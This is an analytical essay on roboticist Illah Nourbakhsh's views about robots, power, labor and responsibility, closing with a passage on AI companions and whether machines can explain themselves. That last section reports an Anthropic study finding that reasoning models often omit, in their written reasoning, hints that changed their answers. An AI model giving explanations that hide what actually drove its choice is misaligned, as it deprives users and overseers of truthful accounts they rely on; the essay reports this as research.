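# Illah Nourbakhsh on Robots, Power and the Social Effects of AI

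## Nourbakhsh's career and his definition of a robot

Illah Reza Nourbakhsh (born 1970) is a professor of robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who writes about how robots and artificial intelligence affect society. He directs the university's CREATE Lab (Community Robotics, Education and Technology Empowerment), which builds sensing and data tools with community groups. His books include *Robot Futures* (MIT Press, 2013), for general readers, and the textbook *AI and Humanity* (2020), written with Jennifer Keating. He argues that robots tend to strengthen corporations and other large institutions, make it harder to hold anyone responsible when something goes wrong, and change how people treat one another. He does not think these effects are inevitable, and he believes the same technology could give ordinary communities powers that so far only governments and companies have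 had.

The argument depends heavily on what he counts as a robot, which is a good deal more than most people would.

### Career

Nourbakhsh earned his three degrees in computer science at Stanford and joined Carnegie Mellon in 1997, according to the university's staff profile, *Illah Nourbakhsh*. *Illah Nourbakhsh*, a profile by the Pittsburgh education network Remake Learning, traces the direction of his career to his noticing, as a doctoral student, how many of his peers used technology for military purposes. In 2004 he took leave to lead the Robotics Group at NASA's Ames Research Center while the agency was landing its two Mars Exploration Rovers. He criticizes robotics as an insider who co-wrote a textbook on mobile robots and ran Carnegie Mellon's master's program in the field.

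In his technical research, he studies how people and robots work together, particularly what people learn from doing so. On his CMU Robotics Institute page, *Illah Nourbakhsh*, he calls such an interaction "effective" only if formal measures of human learning show a significant result. This standard is unusual for an engineer because it doesn't consider the machine's own performance. His books apply a similar standard to whole societies.

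His posts since then lean towards ethics and community work. In 2018 Carnegie Mellon made him the first K&L Gates Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies, a chair endowed by a law firm (CMU Robotics Institute, 2018). The philosopher Alex John London now holds that chair, and the university honored him as its new holder in November 2023. Some outside profiles still give Nourbakhsh the old title, but the university lists him as Kavcic-Moura Professor of Robotics. He is also executive director of its Center for Shared Prosperity, founded in 2021. On a podcast of The Heinz Endowments, a Pittsburgh foundation, he said, "What I do is fundamentally about empowerment." He also spoke about his birth in Iran and how the hostage crisis of 1979 shaped his sense of empathy.

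### Why the lab takes no defense money

Military funding is common in American robotics. In *Killer Robots Cast Long Shadows Over Academe*, an opinion piece opposing such funding, the Carnegie Mellon doctoral student Pollak (2017) listed the Army Research Laboratory, the Office of Naval Research and the defense research agency DARPA among the sponsors of the university's Robotics Institute. The institute's engineering center built Gladiator, a robotic vehicle with machine guns, for the Office of Naval Research in 2005, and Black Knight, an unmanned combat vehicle, for the contractor BAE Systems in 2008. In Connecticut Public's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame* (2014), the NPR reporter Steve Henn found it hard to name an academic roboticist who had never taken military funding, and cited Nourbakhsh as one of the few.

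Nourbakhsh explained the refusal to a Pittsburgh radio station, whose interview appears in CBS News' *CMU Robotics Professor Warns Of Growing Technology*. He wants to build things that he wants people to use, and would rather not spend years on a "killing machine that we hope nobody ever has to use." He also objects morally to helping create something that can kill a human being. He does not judge his colleagues by this standard, and said that he respects those whose defense projects improve people's lives, especially over the long term. His own lab relies on local foundations instead.

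Nourbakhsh is wary of military projects with a humanitarian purpose. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, DARPA ran a contest for robots that could enter a damaged plant, open doors, turn valves and drive an ordinary car. Nourbakhsh granted that such a machine could do good, but he told Henn that a robot that can drive a car, climb a ladder and work a jackhammer can also handle an AK-47 and operate the controls of conventional military vehicles.

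This point about dexterity is sound, but it applies to any sponsor. A hand that can turn a valve can hold a rifle whether the Pentagon or a charity paid for it, so dual use alone gives no reason to turn down one sponsor and accept another. The sponsors differ in the kind of research they encourage. Nourbakhsh thinks DARPA is steering roboticists towards machines that make complex decisions quickly and independently, and so towards the point where a robot decides when to kill. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers who press for limits on armed robots, lists him among its experts in *Illah Nourbakhsh*.

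Turning down the money does not stop the military from using his ideas. Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Allison of the US Air Force Academy reviewed *Robot Futures* warmly in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He thought the book's advertising robots, which watch people and adapt to them, had an obvious use in psychological operations.

### What counts as a robot

Early in *Robot Futures*, Nourbakhsh writes that modern robotics is about how anything can perceive the world, make sense of its surroundings and then "act to push back on the world and make change." In *Bot Like Me*, a review of the book, the critic Rob Horning (2013) rightly draws attention to the word "anything", since the definition contains only these three requirements.

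Perception means interpreting sensor data, such as working out from a camera's grid of brightness values that a chair is in the way. Cognition is whatever process leads from that fact to a decision about what to do, and action is the physical result. A garden system that looks nothing like a person can do all three by measuring soil moisture, working out that the lawn will not last until the next rain and opening a valve.

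Roboticists have never agreed on what counts as a robot. Jordan (2016), in *Robots*, describes one camp that accepts any device able to sense, reason and act on its physical environment, which is close to Nourbakhsh's position. Others insist that a robot must move through space, which rules out a smart thermostat, or that it must be autonomous, which rules out many factory tools. Bernard Roth, a Stanford mechanical engineer whom Jordan quotes, doubts that everyone will ever agree on a definition. He thinks people call a machine a robot when it takes over something they associate with humans, and go back to calling it a machine once they are used to it. The word's meaning has also changed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the robots in Karel Čapek's 1920 play were soulless humans made of protoplasm.

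In the book, Nourbakhsh calls robotic technologies the "living glue" between the physical and the digital, which helps explain why he defines robots so broadly. Publishers Weekly's *Robot Futures* (2013) quotes the phrase. His *Wall Street Journal* essay, *Robotics* (Nourbakhsh, 2014), illustrates the idea with a house-hunter in 2035 who tours an apartment with a robot estate agent. The robot projects furniture into the rooms, including table lamps that the buyer had glanced at in a digital storefront the week before. An advertising system had tracked the glance. The buyer orders a lamp, and a 3D printer makes it before the buyer gets home. Software alone can neither detect the glance nor make the lamp. It needs something that senses and something that acts, and these are the parts Nourbakhsh means by "glue".

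Carnegie Mellon University (2013), announcing the book, summarized his claim that robots are more than wondrous machines and are a "new species" bridging the material and digital worlds. This other phrase is plainly a metaphor, conveying that a robot with access to the whole internet and a body in the street has a combination of abilities that neither people nor earlier machines had. Horning fairly complains that such phrases attribute to robots an agency that the rest of the book does not claim for them.

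### Four test cases

The Roomba, a disc-shaped robotic vacuum cleaner, easily meets Nourbakhsh's definition of a robot. It detects walls and the edges of stairs, then chooses a new direction and drives off. Yet in *Coming Robot Dystopia*, his 2015 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Nourbakhsh classes robotic vacuum cleaners as "robotic appliances," machines that follow fixed directions and make no decisions of their own. He still calls them robots, so his definition must allow for degrees of cognition and require very little of it.

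The definition does not specify how much sense a machine must make of its surroundings to count as a robot, which makes the garage-door opener, one of Horning's examples, hard to classify. The common kind receives a radio signal, runs a motor and reverses the door if something breaks a beam of light near the floor. It senses and acts, with a single fixed rule connecting the two. Most people would say that one rule does not amount to making sense of the surroundings. With a camera and software that recognizes the owner's car, the same opener becomes a robot.

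Smartphones are weakest at action. A phone registers location, movement and sound, and its software interprets them well, but it then only lights up or buzzes, and the owner has to do the rest. Horning nevertheless calls it the most effective of today's commonplace robots, and Allison also reads the book as including smartphones. Nourbakhsh himself is more careful, writing that each new way in which phones enter daily life also makes *robots* better at detecting and responding to their environment. This treats the phone as a source of sensing for other machines, which fits his definition better. But when a phone unlocks the front door as it comes near the house, the phone and the lock together sense, interpret and act.

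By this definition, a chatbot that only exchanges text with its user is not a robot, however clever it is, because it neither perceives the physical world nor moves anything in it. Giving it tools to search the web or send email does not make it a robot, because it still works only in the digital world. A chatbot that orders the lamp from the 2035 story is harder to classify. It indirectly meets the requirement of action by changing a room, but it fails the requirement of perception because it has never perceived that room. If the chatbot is connected to a camera and a robot arm, the whole assembly is a robot, with the chatbot supplying the cognition. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2023) reports a minimal consensus that a robot is a human-made physical entity that can sense and can produce physical effects. By that definition too, the assembly is a robot and the software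 alone is not.

### What the broad definition gains and loses

The breadth of his definition matters most for the hopeful half of his argument. Nourbakhsh wrote in 2014 that robot innovation is at heart about "disruptively inexpensive sensors, networks and data processors." Communities can use these tools to track air pollution or monitor groundwater. Because his definition doesn't require a robot to have wheels or arms, it covers even an air monitor on a porch. He can therefore argue that the same technology harms or helps communities depending on who owns it and for what purpose. In *Illah Nourbakhsh on What Would You Research If You Did Not Have to Worry About Grants*, a 2013 reply for the website Robohub, he proposed tools that would let citizens reinterpret source data for themselves, and called this "the stuff of robotics, through and through."

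An air monitor perceives and its software interprets, but the residents do the acting, so by the three-part test the network is about as much of a robot as a smartphone is. To include it, Nourbakhsh quietly switches from defining robots by function to describing them by their components, which is a much looser standard. Participants in a 2016 Robohub discussion pointed out that if robotics is a set of enabling technologies, nearly everything is a robot, from the toaster to the house.

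A category that wide makes general claims about robots hard to assess, so anyone making such a claim has to specify which robots it covers. Nourbakhsh worries that people will bully robots and become coarser as a result. That fear is reasonable for a machine with a face but makes no sense for a moisture sensor. His worries about surveillance apply fully to the sensor network but hardly at all to a simple factory arm.

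Horning objects to the broad definition on political grounds. "The broader the concept of robot, the more we can blame on them," he writes. He thinks people already use robots as scapegoats for de-skilled work, invasive surveillance and the killing of civilians, all of which other people chose. The danger is real, but Nourbakhsh's definition does not create it, because he mostly uses it to draw attention to the firms and governments behind the machines, and readers who keep asking who owns a sensor will not blame the device itself.

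### How *Robot Futures* works

The book is 133 pages long. Each chapter opens with a fictional scene set later in this century, then explains the real technology behind it and follows the social consequences. *Slate*'s reviewer, quoted in Penguin Random House's *Robot Futures*, liked the scenes best. They include malfunctioning toy helicopters that people steer with their eyes, and infidelity by robot.

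A library record for *Robot futures* lists six chapters. "New Mediocracy" is about advertising that studies its audience, and "Robot Smog" is about public space full of cheap homemade machines. "Dehumanizing Robots" covers how people will treat robots and, as a result, each other. "Attention Dilution Disorder" is about telepresence, which means using remotely operated robots to be present and act somewhere else, and what happens to people who are in several places at once. "Brainspotting" covers the technology's move into the human body, and "Which Robot Future? A Way Forward" contains his proposals. Open Library's *Robot futures* (2018) lists one more entry, "The Near Future Robot Primer."

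The plural in the title is deliberate, because Nourbakhsh does not believe that technology's course is predetermined. Horning credits him with rejecting the view, which he associates with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that resisting technology is useless. Nourbakhsh said he hoped the book would help readers prepare "so that people and communities can influence how the robot future unfolds."

Stories like these can make a possible outcome vivid, but they cannot show that it is likely. Horning also criticized the separation between chapters, which leaves each catastrophe "trapped in its separate snow globe." In the advertising chapter, corporations run the robots and steer everyone else. In the chapter on homemade machines, anyone can build a robot and nobody is in control. Both could happen, in different places or to different people, but Nourbakhsh does not work out which would dominate or whether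 one would check the other. This is a serious gap because his main subject is power.

The last chapter comes closest to filling this gap. According to Allison, Nourbakhsh argues there that current research and funding make institutions more capable at society's expense, and that someone has to deliberately restore the balance. He proposes public-minded funding, stricter engineering ethics, technology education, and research that starts from what communities need. Horning replies that all of these require political engagement and collective action, and that recent technology has a mixed record with both.

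## How robots shift power to their owners

Nourbakhsh makes most of his argument that robots favor their owners in three essays published between 2013 and 2015. He writes that robots let firms find out what makes people buy, and that they shift income from workers to the owners of machines. He also fears that robotic limbs and brain implants will give the rich abilities that other people cannot afford. Of these claims, the one about work can be tested against the most evidence, which partly supports it.

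### Advertising that runs experiments

In his 2015 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Nourbakhsh begins his argument about data with the premise that democracy and capitalism both assume that informed people, choosing freely and rationally, will together produce the best outcome for society. People therefore need access to information and the power to make choices. He then argues that many firms no longer charge their users and instead make money from records of what those users do, often without their knowledge. Google, for example, analyzed searches and emails to target advertising.

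Robots extend this business to the street. Nourbakhsh expected billboards to track a passer-by's pupils from meters away, estimate the person's age and gender, and infer their mood from their face. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere were already developing the pupil tracking.

A billboard like that can run experiments all day. Suppose it shows a lamp in a cozy family room to half of the thirty-year-olds who walk past, and the same lamp with a discount to the other half. It records who slows down, who smiles and who later buys, and the next day it shows everyone of that age the version that worked better. After enough rounds the firm knows what influences each group of customers, who know nothing about the tests. Nourbakhsh concludes that people then lack both the information and the freedom of choice that the first premise requires.

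His story of the house-hunter and the lamp, from *Robotics — A Robot Invasion Is Near* (Nourbakhsh, 2014), follows the same steps. The buyer glances at the lamps once, and they keep appearing wherever the buyer looks. Finally, the robot estate agent shows them again during a tour of the apartment. Its owners join the tour by telepresence from Florida, over a link that is "probably free" because product placement pays for it. The buyer turns down the apartment but orders a lamp, so only the advertiser makes a sale.

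But the buyer may simply like the lamp. The story doesn't show whether the advertising created the wish for it or only reminded the buyer of it, and the claim about free choice depends on which it was. Nourbakhsh doesn't estimate how strongly such advertising changes behavior, and he needs to, because markets have always survived some persuasion. Extending the argument to democracy takes a further step, since somebody would have to use these methods on voters, and the essays describe only shoppers. His narrower point about unequal knowledge is much safer, because the advertiser holds a record of the buyer's glance that the buyer cannot inspect, even if the advertisement has little effect.

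### Two meanings of robot smog

In the 2014 essay, "robot smog" is what people suffer when every marketing robot constantly seeks their attention and has detailed information about their tastes. Nourbakhsh had used the phrase a year earlier, in *Robot Futures*, to describe public space full of homemade machines.

In *When DIY Robots Invade*, adapted from the book, Nourbakhsh describes Rufus Terrill, a former marine who bought a bar in Atlanta in 2004. To drive away vagrants and drug users, Terrill built BumBot out of an electric scooter, a meat smoker and the lights of a Camaro. He could scold loiterers from a distance through its loudspeaker, and it also had a water cannon. Nourbakhsh expects millions of people to build such robots as parts get cheaper. He compares them to the amateurs who filled the web with blinking animations in the late 1990s, once software let anyone publish a page.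 People could escape an ugly website by leaving their desks, but they may have to physically remove a neighbor's robot from their garden.

In both versions, bystanders cannot switch the robots off. But the owners differ, which supports Horning's objection about incompatible futures. He also finds the fear of homemade robots paternalistic, because it implies that experts should build robots for communities and individuals should not tinker.

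In Nourbakhsh's example, a homemade robot called BumBot, a scooter with a water cannon, gave a bar owner power over people who had nowhere else to go. Even a homemade robot therefore favored its owner over everyone else. But if almost anyone can make a robot in a weekend, ownership should not become concentrated, and Nourbakhsh has to explain why a small elite would still end up with most of the power. One explanation is that only a large organization can collect the buying habits of a million strangers, which a robot like BumBot cannot do. Nourbakhsh never makes this argument, but it follows from his argument about data.

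### Why a mediocre robot can replace a person

Nourbakhsh discussed jobs in a 2013 essay on the "robot middle class", which appeared in *MIT Technology Review* and on Quartz. He starts with a chart by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT that shows US productivity, output, employment and income rising together from 1953 until the mid-1980s. Median household income then levels off, and employment flattens about a decade later, while productivity and output keep climbing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that technology is one cause of this divergence, and Nourbakhsh asks what robots will add.

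Nourbakhsh argues that a robot can replace a worker without doing the job as well. The automated checkout at a grocery store is slower than a clerk, harder to use and makes more mistakes. The store installs it anyway because it saves money, and customers bear much of the burden of its faults by waiting. Baxter, a two-armed factory robot from the Boston company Rethink Robotics, cost $20,000. Nourbakhsh estimated that a firm replacing one employee with a Baxter would recover the price within a year.

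Nourbakhsh gives no wage, so this calculation assumes a worker who earns $12 an hour for 2,000 hours a year. Adding a fifth for taxes and benefits brings the firm's cost to $28,800 a year. The robot is assumed to cost $4,000 a year to run. Its yearly saving is therefore $28,800 times the share of the worker's job it does, minus $4,000. The payback time in years is the robot's price divided by that saving.

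| Share of the job the robot does | Yearly saving | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $24,800 | about 10 months |
| 83% | about $20,000 | about 1 year |
| 50% | $10,400 | about 23 months |
| 37% | about $6,700 | about 3 years |

On these numbers, Nourbakhsh's one-year payback requires a fairly capable robot. A firm willing to wait three years can buy one that does only 37% of the job, provided the firm can cut paid hours by the same share. That is hard with one employee, but a firm with several can dismiss one and give the leftover tasks to the others.

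Nourbakhsh thinks robots will become better than people at other jobs, because machines improve far faster than people do. Workers can retrain, but they would have to do so again and again as robots surpass people at more kinds of work. His 2015 essay extends the threat to almost every job, "blue collar and white collar."

Nourbakhsh argues that a job isn't safe just because it requires human judgment, since a robot can call a person when it meets a hard decision, and one person can help many robots. In the same example with ten workers, labor costs $288,000 a year. Ten robots cost $200,000 to buy and $40,000 a year to run, and a remote supervisor costs another $50,000 a year. By switching to robots, the firm would employ one person instead of ten, save $198,000 a year and recover the purchase price in about twelve months, even though none of the robots can manage alone. One supervisor is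 enough if each robot needs help for less than six minutes an hour and the calls don't pile up.

### The pump from labor to capital

In his 2014 essay, Nourbakhsh argues that the wages saved by using robots go to the robots' owners. He draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the 21st Century* for the claim that income from capital in the United States is distributed even more unequally than income from work. If robots turn wages into returns on machines, then more of the country's income goes to fewer people. He calls this an "accelerating pump from labor to capital" and expects a "robot-ownership gap" by 2035 that is far larger than today's inequality between workers.

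The pump needs two further conditions, which he does not discuss. First, the firm in the example has to keep its $198,000. If its rivals buy the same robots and cut their prices, much of the money goes to customers, many of whom are workers. Second, ownership of the robots has to stay in few hands. IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* agrees with Nourbakhsh that the effect on inequality depends on who owns the machines, but treats ownership as something that can change, which makes the outcome less certain. Workers who own part of the robots that replace them could earn more from capital than from their jobs.

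### Brooks and Wolf

Rodney Brooks, who founded Rethink Robotics, had the opposite worry. He feared that engineers would take too long to make robots smart enough (Brooks, 2013, *Not Enough Robots*). China had already passed its peak number of nineteen-year-olds, and the populations of Japan, Europe and the United States were aging too. He wanted robots to lift old people out of bed and clean up after them, so that the remaining young people could keep them company.

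Brooks is right that a shortage of workers changes the argument, because someone who loses a job to a robot can find another. Nourbakhsh's essay partly concedes this by listing home care for the aging among robots' benefits. But the two men also weigh higher wages differently. Brooks observes that scarce labor had sharply raised Chinese wages and would raise the pay of nurses and care workers, which he calls good for them but a burden on the elderly poor. Robots would relieve that burden by holding pay down, so they can weaken workers' bargaining power even in a society that needs more robots.

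In an essay in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* as Nourbakhsh's (Tobe, 2015, *In the future, robots will be ubiquitous*), the *Financial Times* commentator Martin Wolf doubted that machines were replacing people on a large scale. If they were, each remaining worker should be producing much more. But Wolf's figures, reproduced in Afflictor's *Who Really Cares About The Internet*, show that growth in US output per worker slowed from 2.3% a year between 1891 and 1972 to 1.3% a year between 2004 and 2012.

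The checkout machine is Nourbakhsh's best reply to the evidence of slow productivity growth. A machine that is barely cheaper than a clerk adds almost nothing to output, but it still moves the clerk's wage to the store and the machine's manufacturer. Mediocre robots can therefore take jobs even while productivity grows slowly. Slow growth is much harder to reconcile with his claim in the 2014 essay that robots let companies reach "impossible levels of productivity."

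Wolf shares the worry about distribution. In *Same as It Ever Was*, a summary for the CFA Institute, Szudejko (2015) reports that Wolf expects more income to flow to highly skilled workers and the owners of machinery. *Evaluating the Future—and Managing It* (2015), a blog post that quotes Wolf at length, gives his conclusion that institutions, not technology, decide the outcome. He suggests that the state could take an automatic share of the income from the property it protects. In his 2013 essay, Nourbakhsh calls for "explicit policy changes" but names none.

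### What happened to Baxter, wages and jobs

Baxter did not start a revolution. Its maker, Rethink, closed on October 3, 2018, after raising nearly $150 million and selling fewer robots than it had expected, according to The Robot Report. HAHN Group, a German company, bought its technology. ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* blames designs that did not suit the small and medium-sized manufacturers Rethink was targeting. Rethink's Danish rival Universal Robots, which also made robots to work alongside people, had meanwhile reached revenues of almost $250 million. So there was demand for such robots, but Nourbakhsh picked the wrong machine. A robot had to do more to be "good enough" than his essay implies, and Baxter's low price did not make up for how little of the job it could do.

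The figures for labor's share of income seem to support Nourbakhsh's argument better. Workers received 52.8% of the income of US businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, gives 66.2% for late 1960. A broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half.

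The pump predicts a fall in labor's share of income, but other causes could also produce one. The Federal Reserve official Barr said in a speech that the decline began in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026), which was long before Nourbakhsh wrote. After 2010 the share mostly stayed between 54% and 57%, which does not look like the effect of an accelerating pump until very recently. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, that labor's share could keep falling while gains go to capital and a limited number of firms. Roytburg attributes the productivity gains behind record profit margins to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, and says the gains largely predate AI. Nourbakhsh would expect automation to be among these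 causes, but no one in the article says how much of the decline in labor's share it explains.

Productivity has also picked up since Wolf wrote. Output per hour rose by a respectable 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported that in the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% across business but only 0.3% in manufacturing. One quarter proves little, but factory robots were clearly not driving the increase.

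The evidence on jobs is mixed and mostly concerns software. Brynjolfsson, whose chart opened the 2013 essay, studied payroll records with colleagues in 2025. They found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations fared better, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026). In a separate study of customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped novices most. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites an estimate of 16% for the early-career decline. It also cites Chandar (2025), who found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a national survey. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found employment gains on average in exposed sectors, but losses where AI substitutes for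 workers more directly.

AI's ability to do the work has grown much faster than any measured loss of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from real paid freelance projects to measure how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Nourbakhsh's argument doesn't depend on AI meeting this standard, since stores bought the automated checkout even though it would fail such a test. Some of the results in the other 58.7% may already be good enough for a client who cares mainly about price. Still, a project is only part of a job, and the index doesn't measure whether anyone was dismissed.

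All of this work is digital, and software that only exchanges files is not a robot by Nourbakhsh's definition. His economic reasoning still applies, because a firm comparing a wage with a software subscription makes the same calculation as one comparing a wage with the price of a Baxter robot. If anything, the calculation is easier with a subscription, because the firm doesn't have to recover a $20,000 purchase price.

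### Robotic limbs and brain implants

After discussing machines that replace people, Nourbakhsh turned to wearable machines in the 2015 essay. He wrote that more than 65 million people depended on wheelchairs, and that the next two decades would "likely see the end of the wheelchair." Laboratories at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and elsewhere were developing robotic legs that sense obstacles and keep their balance. A blind user could decide to go to a coffee shop, and the legs would control each step.

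He calls this an unqualified gain but worries about what follows. Once the legs outperform natural ones, healthy people will want them too. Brain interfaces could develop similarly. In 2015 researchers were mainly reading signals from the brain to control limbs, but he saw no serious obstacle to sending signals back. Skill at mathematics, translation or even music might then depend on having the best equipment. No clear line separates restoring an ability from exceeding it, so a rule that allowed treatment but banned enhancement would be hard to write. If the equipment is expensive, people who already have money will use it to buy further advantages.

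The weak premise here is that enhancements will stay expensive. Elsewhere Nourbakhsh insists that sensors and processors are becoming extremely cheap, and his account of robot smog depends on it. He would have to explain why enhancements won't become cheap too. One possible reason is the cost of surgery. Another is competition, since a cheap implant is little help in an exam or a job interview if a rival has a better one. Competition could keep the gap open even after everyone has some kind of implant.

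The wheelchair forecast runs to 2035. More than half of that time has passed, and wheelchairs are still in everyday use. Robotic legs would have to improve on a device that is simple, stable, fairly cheap and suitable for people who cannot safely stand. By the reasoning of the 2013 essay, wheelchairs may last because, like automated checkouts, they are good enough for many purposes.

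## Responsibility, machine agency and the teaching of AI ethics

Nourbakhsh imagined robotic legs whose wearer chooses only the destination. If the legs knocked over a cyclist, it would not be obvious whether the wearer or the manufacturer should pay. He expects robots to make such questions common and hard to settle. He wants to change how robots present themselves and how universities train the people who build them.

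### Why it is hard to say who is responsible

In a passage of *Robot Futures* that Horning quotes, Nourbakhsh argues that technology obscures responsibility by making products more complex. More people are involved in each new product, which contains far more software than earlier ones and has more intricate controls. Errors become harder to understand, and nobody is "directly or solely responsible" for what the robot does.

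Adjustable autonomy, a robot's ability to switch between human control and acting on its own, adds to the confusion. A delivery robot might steer itself along the sidewalk and hand over to a remote operator at each crossing. If it runs over a pedestrian's foot, the pedestrian cannot tell whether the robot or the operator was driving. Nourbakhsh calls this kind of control a "veil". In his 2015 essay he adds that people who can't tell a machine from a person will treat both the same way, so habits they pick up with robots will spread to how they treat people.

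His hardest case is a robot that lives with its owner and learns from them. Suppose a family buys one to carry laundry and dishes. The manufacturer has set it to move slowly near people, but the father keeps telling it to hurry, and after some months it learns to cut the corner at the top of the stairs. One evening it gets stuck behind a chair. One of the manufacturer's remote operators takes over, frees it and hands control back. Seconds later it cuts the corner and knocks a visitor down the stairs.

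The manufacturer can truthfully say that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The father never told it to cut corners, and the operator was no longer controlling it. No programmer wrote the dangerous behavior, because the robot learned it in the house. Nourbakhsh thinks it would be hard to divide the blame among these people under existing liability law, and that the gap between what robots can do and what regulators can handle will widen every year.

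He also writes that people almost always establish accountability by working out what someone intended, which is too strong. In the United States, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it meant no harm and wasn't careless, and many states make owners pay when their dogs bite. A dog's behavior comes from breeding and upbringing, much as the robot's comes from programming and experience, and courts don't have to separate breeding from upbringing to hold the owner liable. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which covers software, tells courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale and lets them presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

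The law can probably get the visitor compensated, but finding out what went wrong is harder. The cause matters a good deal if the same robot is in 100,000 other homes. Investigators would need a record of who was in control at each moment and of what the robot had learned. The manufacturer is most likely to hold that record and has the most to lose by sharing it.

### Horning's objection

Nourbakhsh writes that "robot cruelty" will test our moral future. Horning thinks even raising the possibility plays down the cruelty of people and tacitly permits more of it. In his view, relations between people and robots are really relations between people, with a machine in the middle. Nourbakhsh treats adjustable autonomy mainly as a convenience for owners who are busy or lazy. Horning points out that an owner can also hand control to a machine to avoid answering for what it does next. The public may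 then see the damage as a kind of natural disaster that nobody could have prevented.

The owner of the Atlanta robot BumBot scolded loiterers himself, so everyone knew whom to blame. If he had let the robot decide when to use its water cannon, he could have blamed the software.

Horning's objection is convincing for an owner like that, but less so for the accident on the stairs, where nobody chose the harm and it is hard to trace. Still, a firm can use a complicated cause as a very good excuse, and an outsider often can't tell whether the firm is confused or hiding something.

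Nourbakhsh later came close to Horning's position. In *Teaching Artificial Intelligence and Humanity*, an article for *Communications of the ACM*, he and Keating discuss legal experts who were considering personhood for self-driving cars, so that the car itself would be liable for an accident. Nourbakhsh and Keating reply that the law gave corporations limited personhood to shield individuals from blame, and that personhood for AI would shield companies and engineers in the same way.

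### Appliances and agents

In the 2015 essay, Nourbakhsh proposes that designers make the limits of robotic appliances obvious. Robotic appliances are his term for machines that make no decisions. They should have no face and should not talk like people or express emotions. In his example, a robotic vacuum cleaner shouldn't tell its owner that it misses him when he is at work.

Robotic agents form goals, make decisions and persuade people that they are doing so. Nourbakhsh says that if designers want to give such machines human qualities, the machines must "accept direct accountability," and people must be able to question them about their knowledge, goals, desires and intentions.

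The rule for appliances is sensible because a human manner would mislead people into expecting understanding and concern that an appliance doesn't have. The rule for agents confuses two meanings of "accountability", explaining an action and bearing the consequences. A robot might explain why it cut the corner, but it can't compensate the visitor or lose its job. Its explanation is evidence for deciding which people should bear the consequences. If "direct accountability" meant that the robot itself took the blame, the rule would let people use the robot as a shield from blame, which Nourbakhsh and Keating later warned about.

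### A chatbot companion and a personal agent

Nourbakhsh's rule about human manner is also easy to apply to chatbots. Senter's teaching case *Chatting with Fictional Characters Generated by AI* describes Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a chatbot named after the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother sued the chatbot's maker, Character.AI, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible.

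A user who asks such a chatbot what it wants will get an answer in character. The goals that matter are the company's, since it decides whether to train the chatbot to keep people talking and how it should respond when a child is in distress. Nourbakhsh's questions are good ones here, but someone has to ask the company rather than the chatbot.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a companion is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default repeat this at least every three hours and suggest a break. Operators also need a procedure for responding to suicidal users. The law covers the simplest part of Nourbakhsh's proposal, not passing for a person, but doesn't require a chatbot to explain its goals. Disclosure alone may achieve little,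 since Character.AI was already reminding users that everything its characters said was made up.

Nourbakhsh himself has treated companions as an open question. *Admoni, Nourbakhsh Prime for Discussion on AI* (Henninger, 2019) reports on a panel about *Marjorie Prime*, a play in which a widow with a failing memory talks to an artificial version of her husband. Nourbakhsh asked when a system may use human social cues, and whether doing so is "manipulation, or care." His colleague Henny Admoni, who builds robots that help people eat and drink, said she loved R2-D2 because it is "completely utilitarian." A feeding robot can do its job without pretending to be anyone, but the widow's companion has to imitate her husband. A strict version of the 2015 rule would probably forbid that companion even if she knew what it was and wanted it.

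A personal agent that books travel and answers email may have no face, name or feelings, and so look like an appliance, yet it decides which flight to buy and what to tell a client. Nourbakhsh's two categories work best when human manner and independent decisions go together. When a machine has one without the other, its decisions are a better reason to demand an explanation than its manner. An agent that buys the wrong nonrefundable ticket, for example, costs its owner money whether or not it seems human.

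Duke University's *Beyond Black Mirror* discusses Amazon's Astro, a home robot that follows people from room to room. In it, the computer scientist Pardis Emami-Naeini warns that such robots converse like a chatbot while their cameras "capture everything" in the household. Someone questioning such a robot would want to know what it was trying to do, what it had recorded and who received the recordings.

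### Whether a machine can explain itself

Today's language models will fluently answer every question on Nourbakhsh's list, so his proposal now depends on whether the answers are true. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

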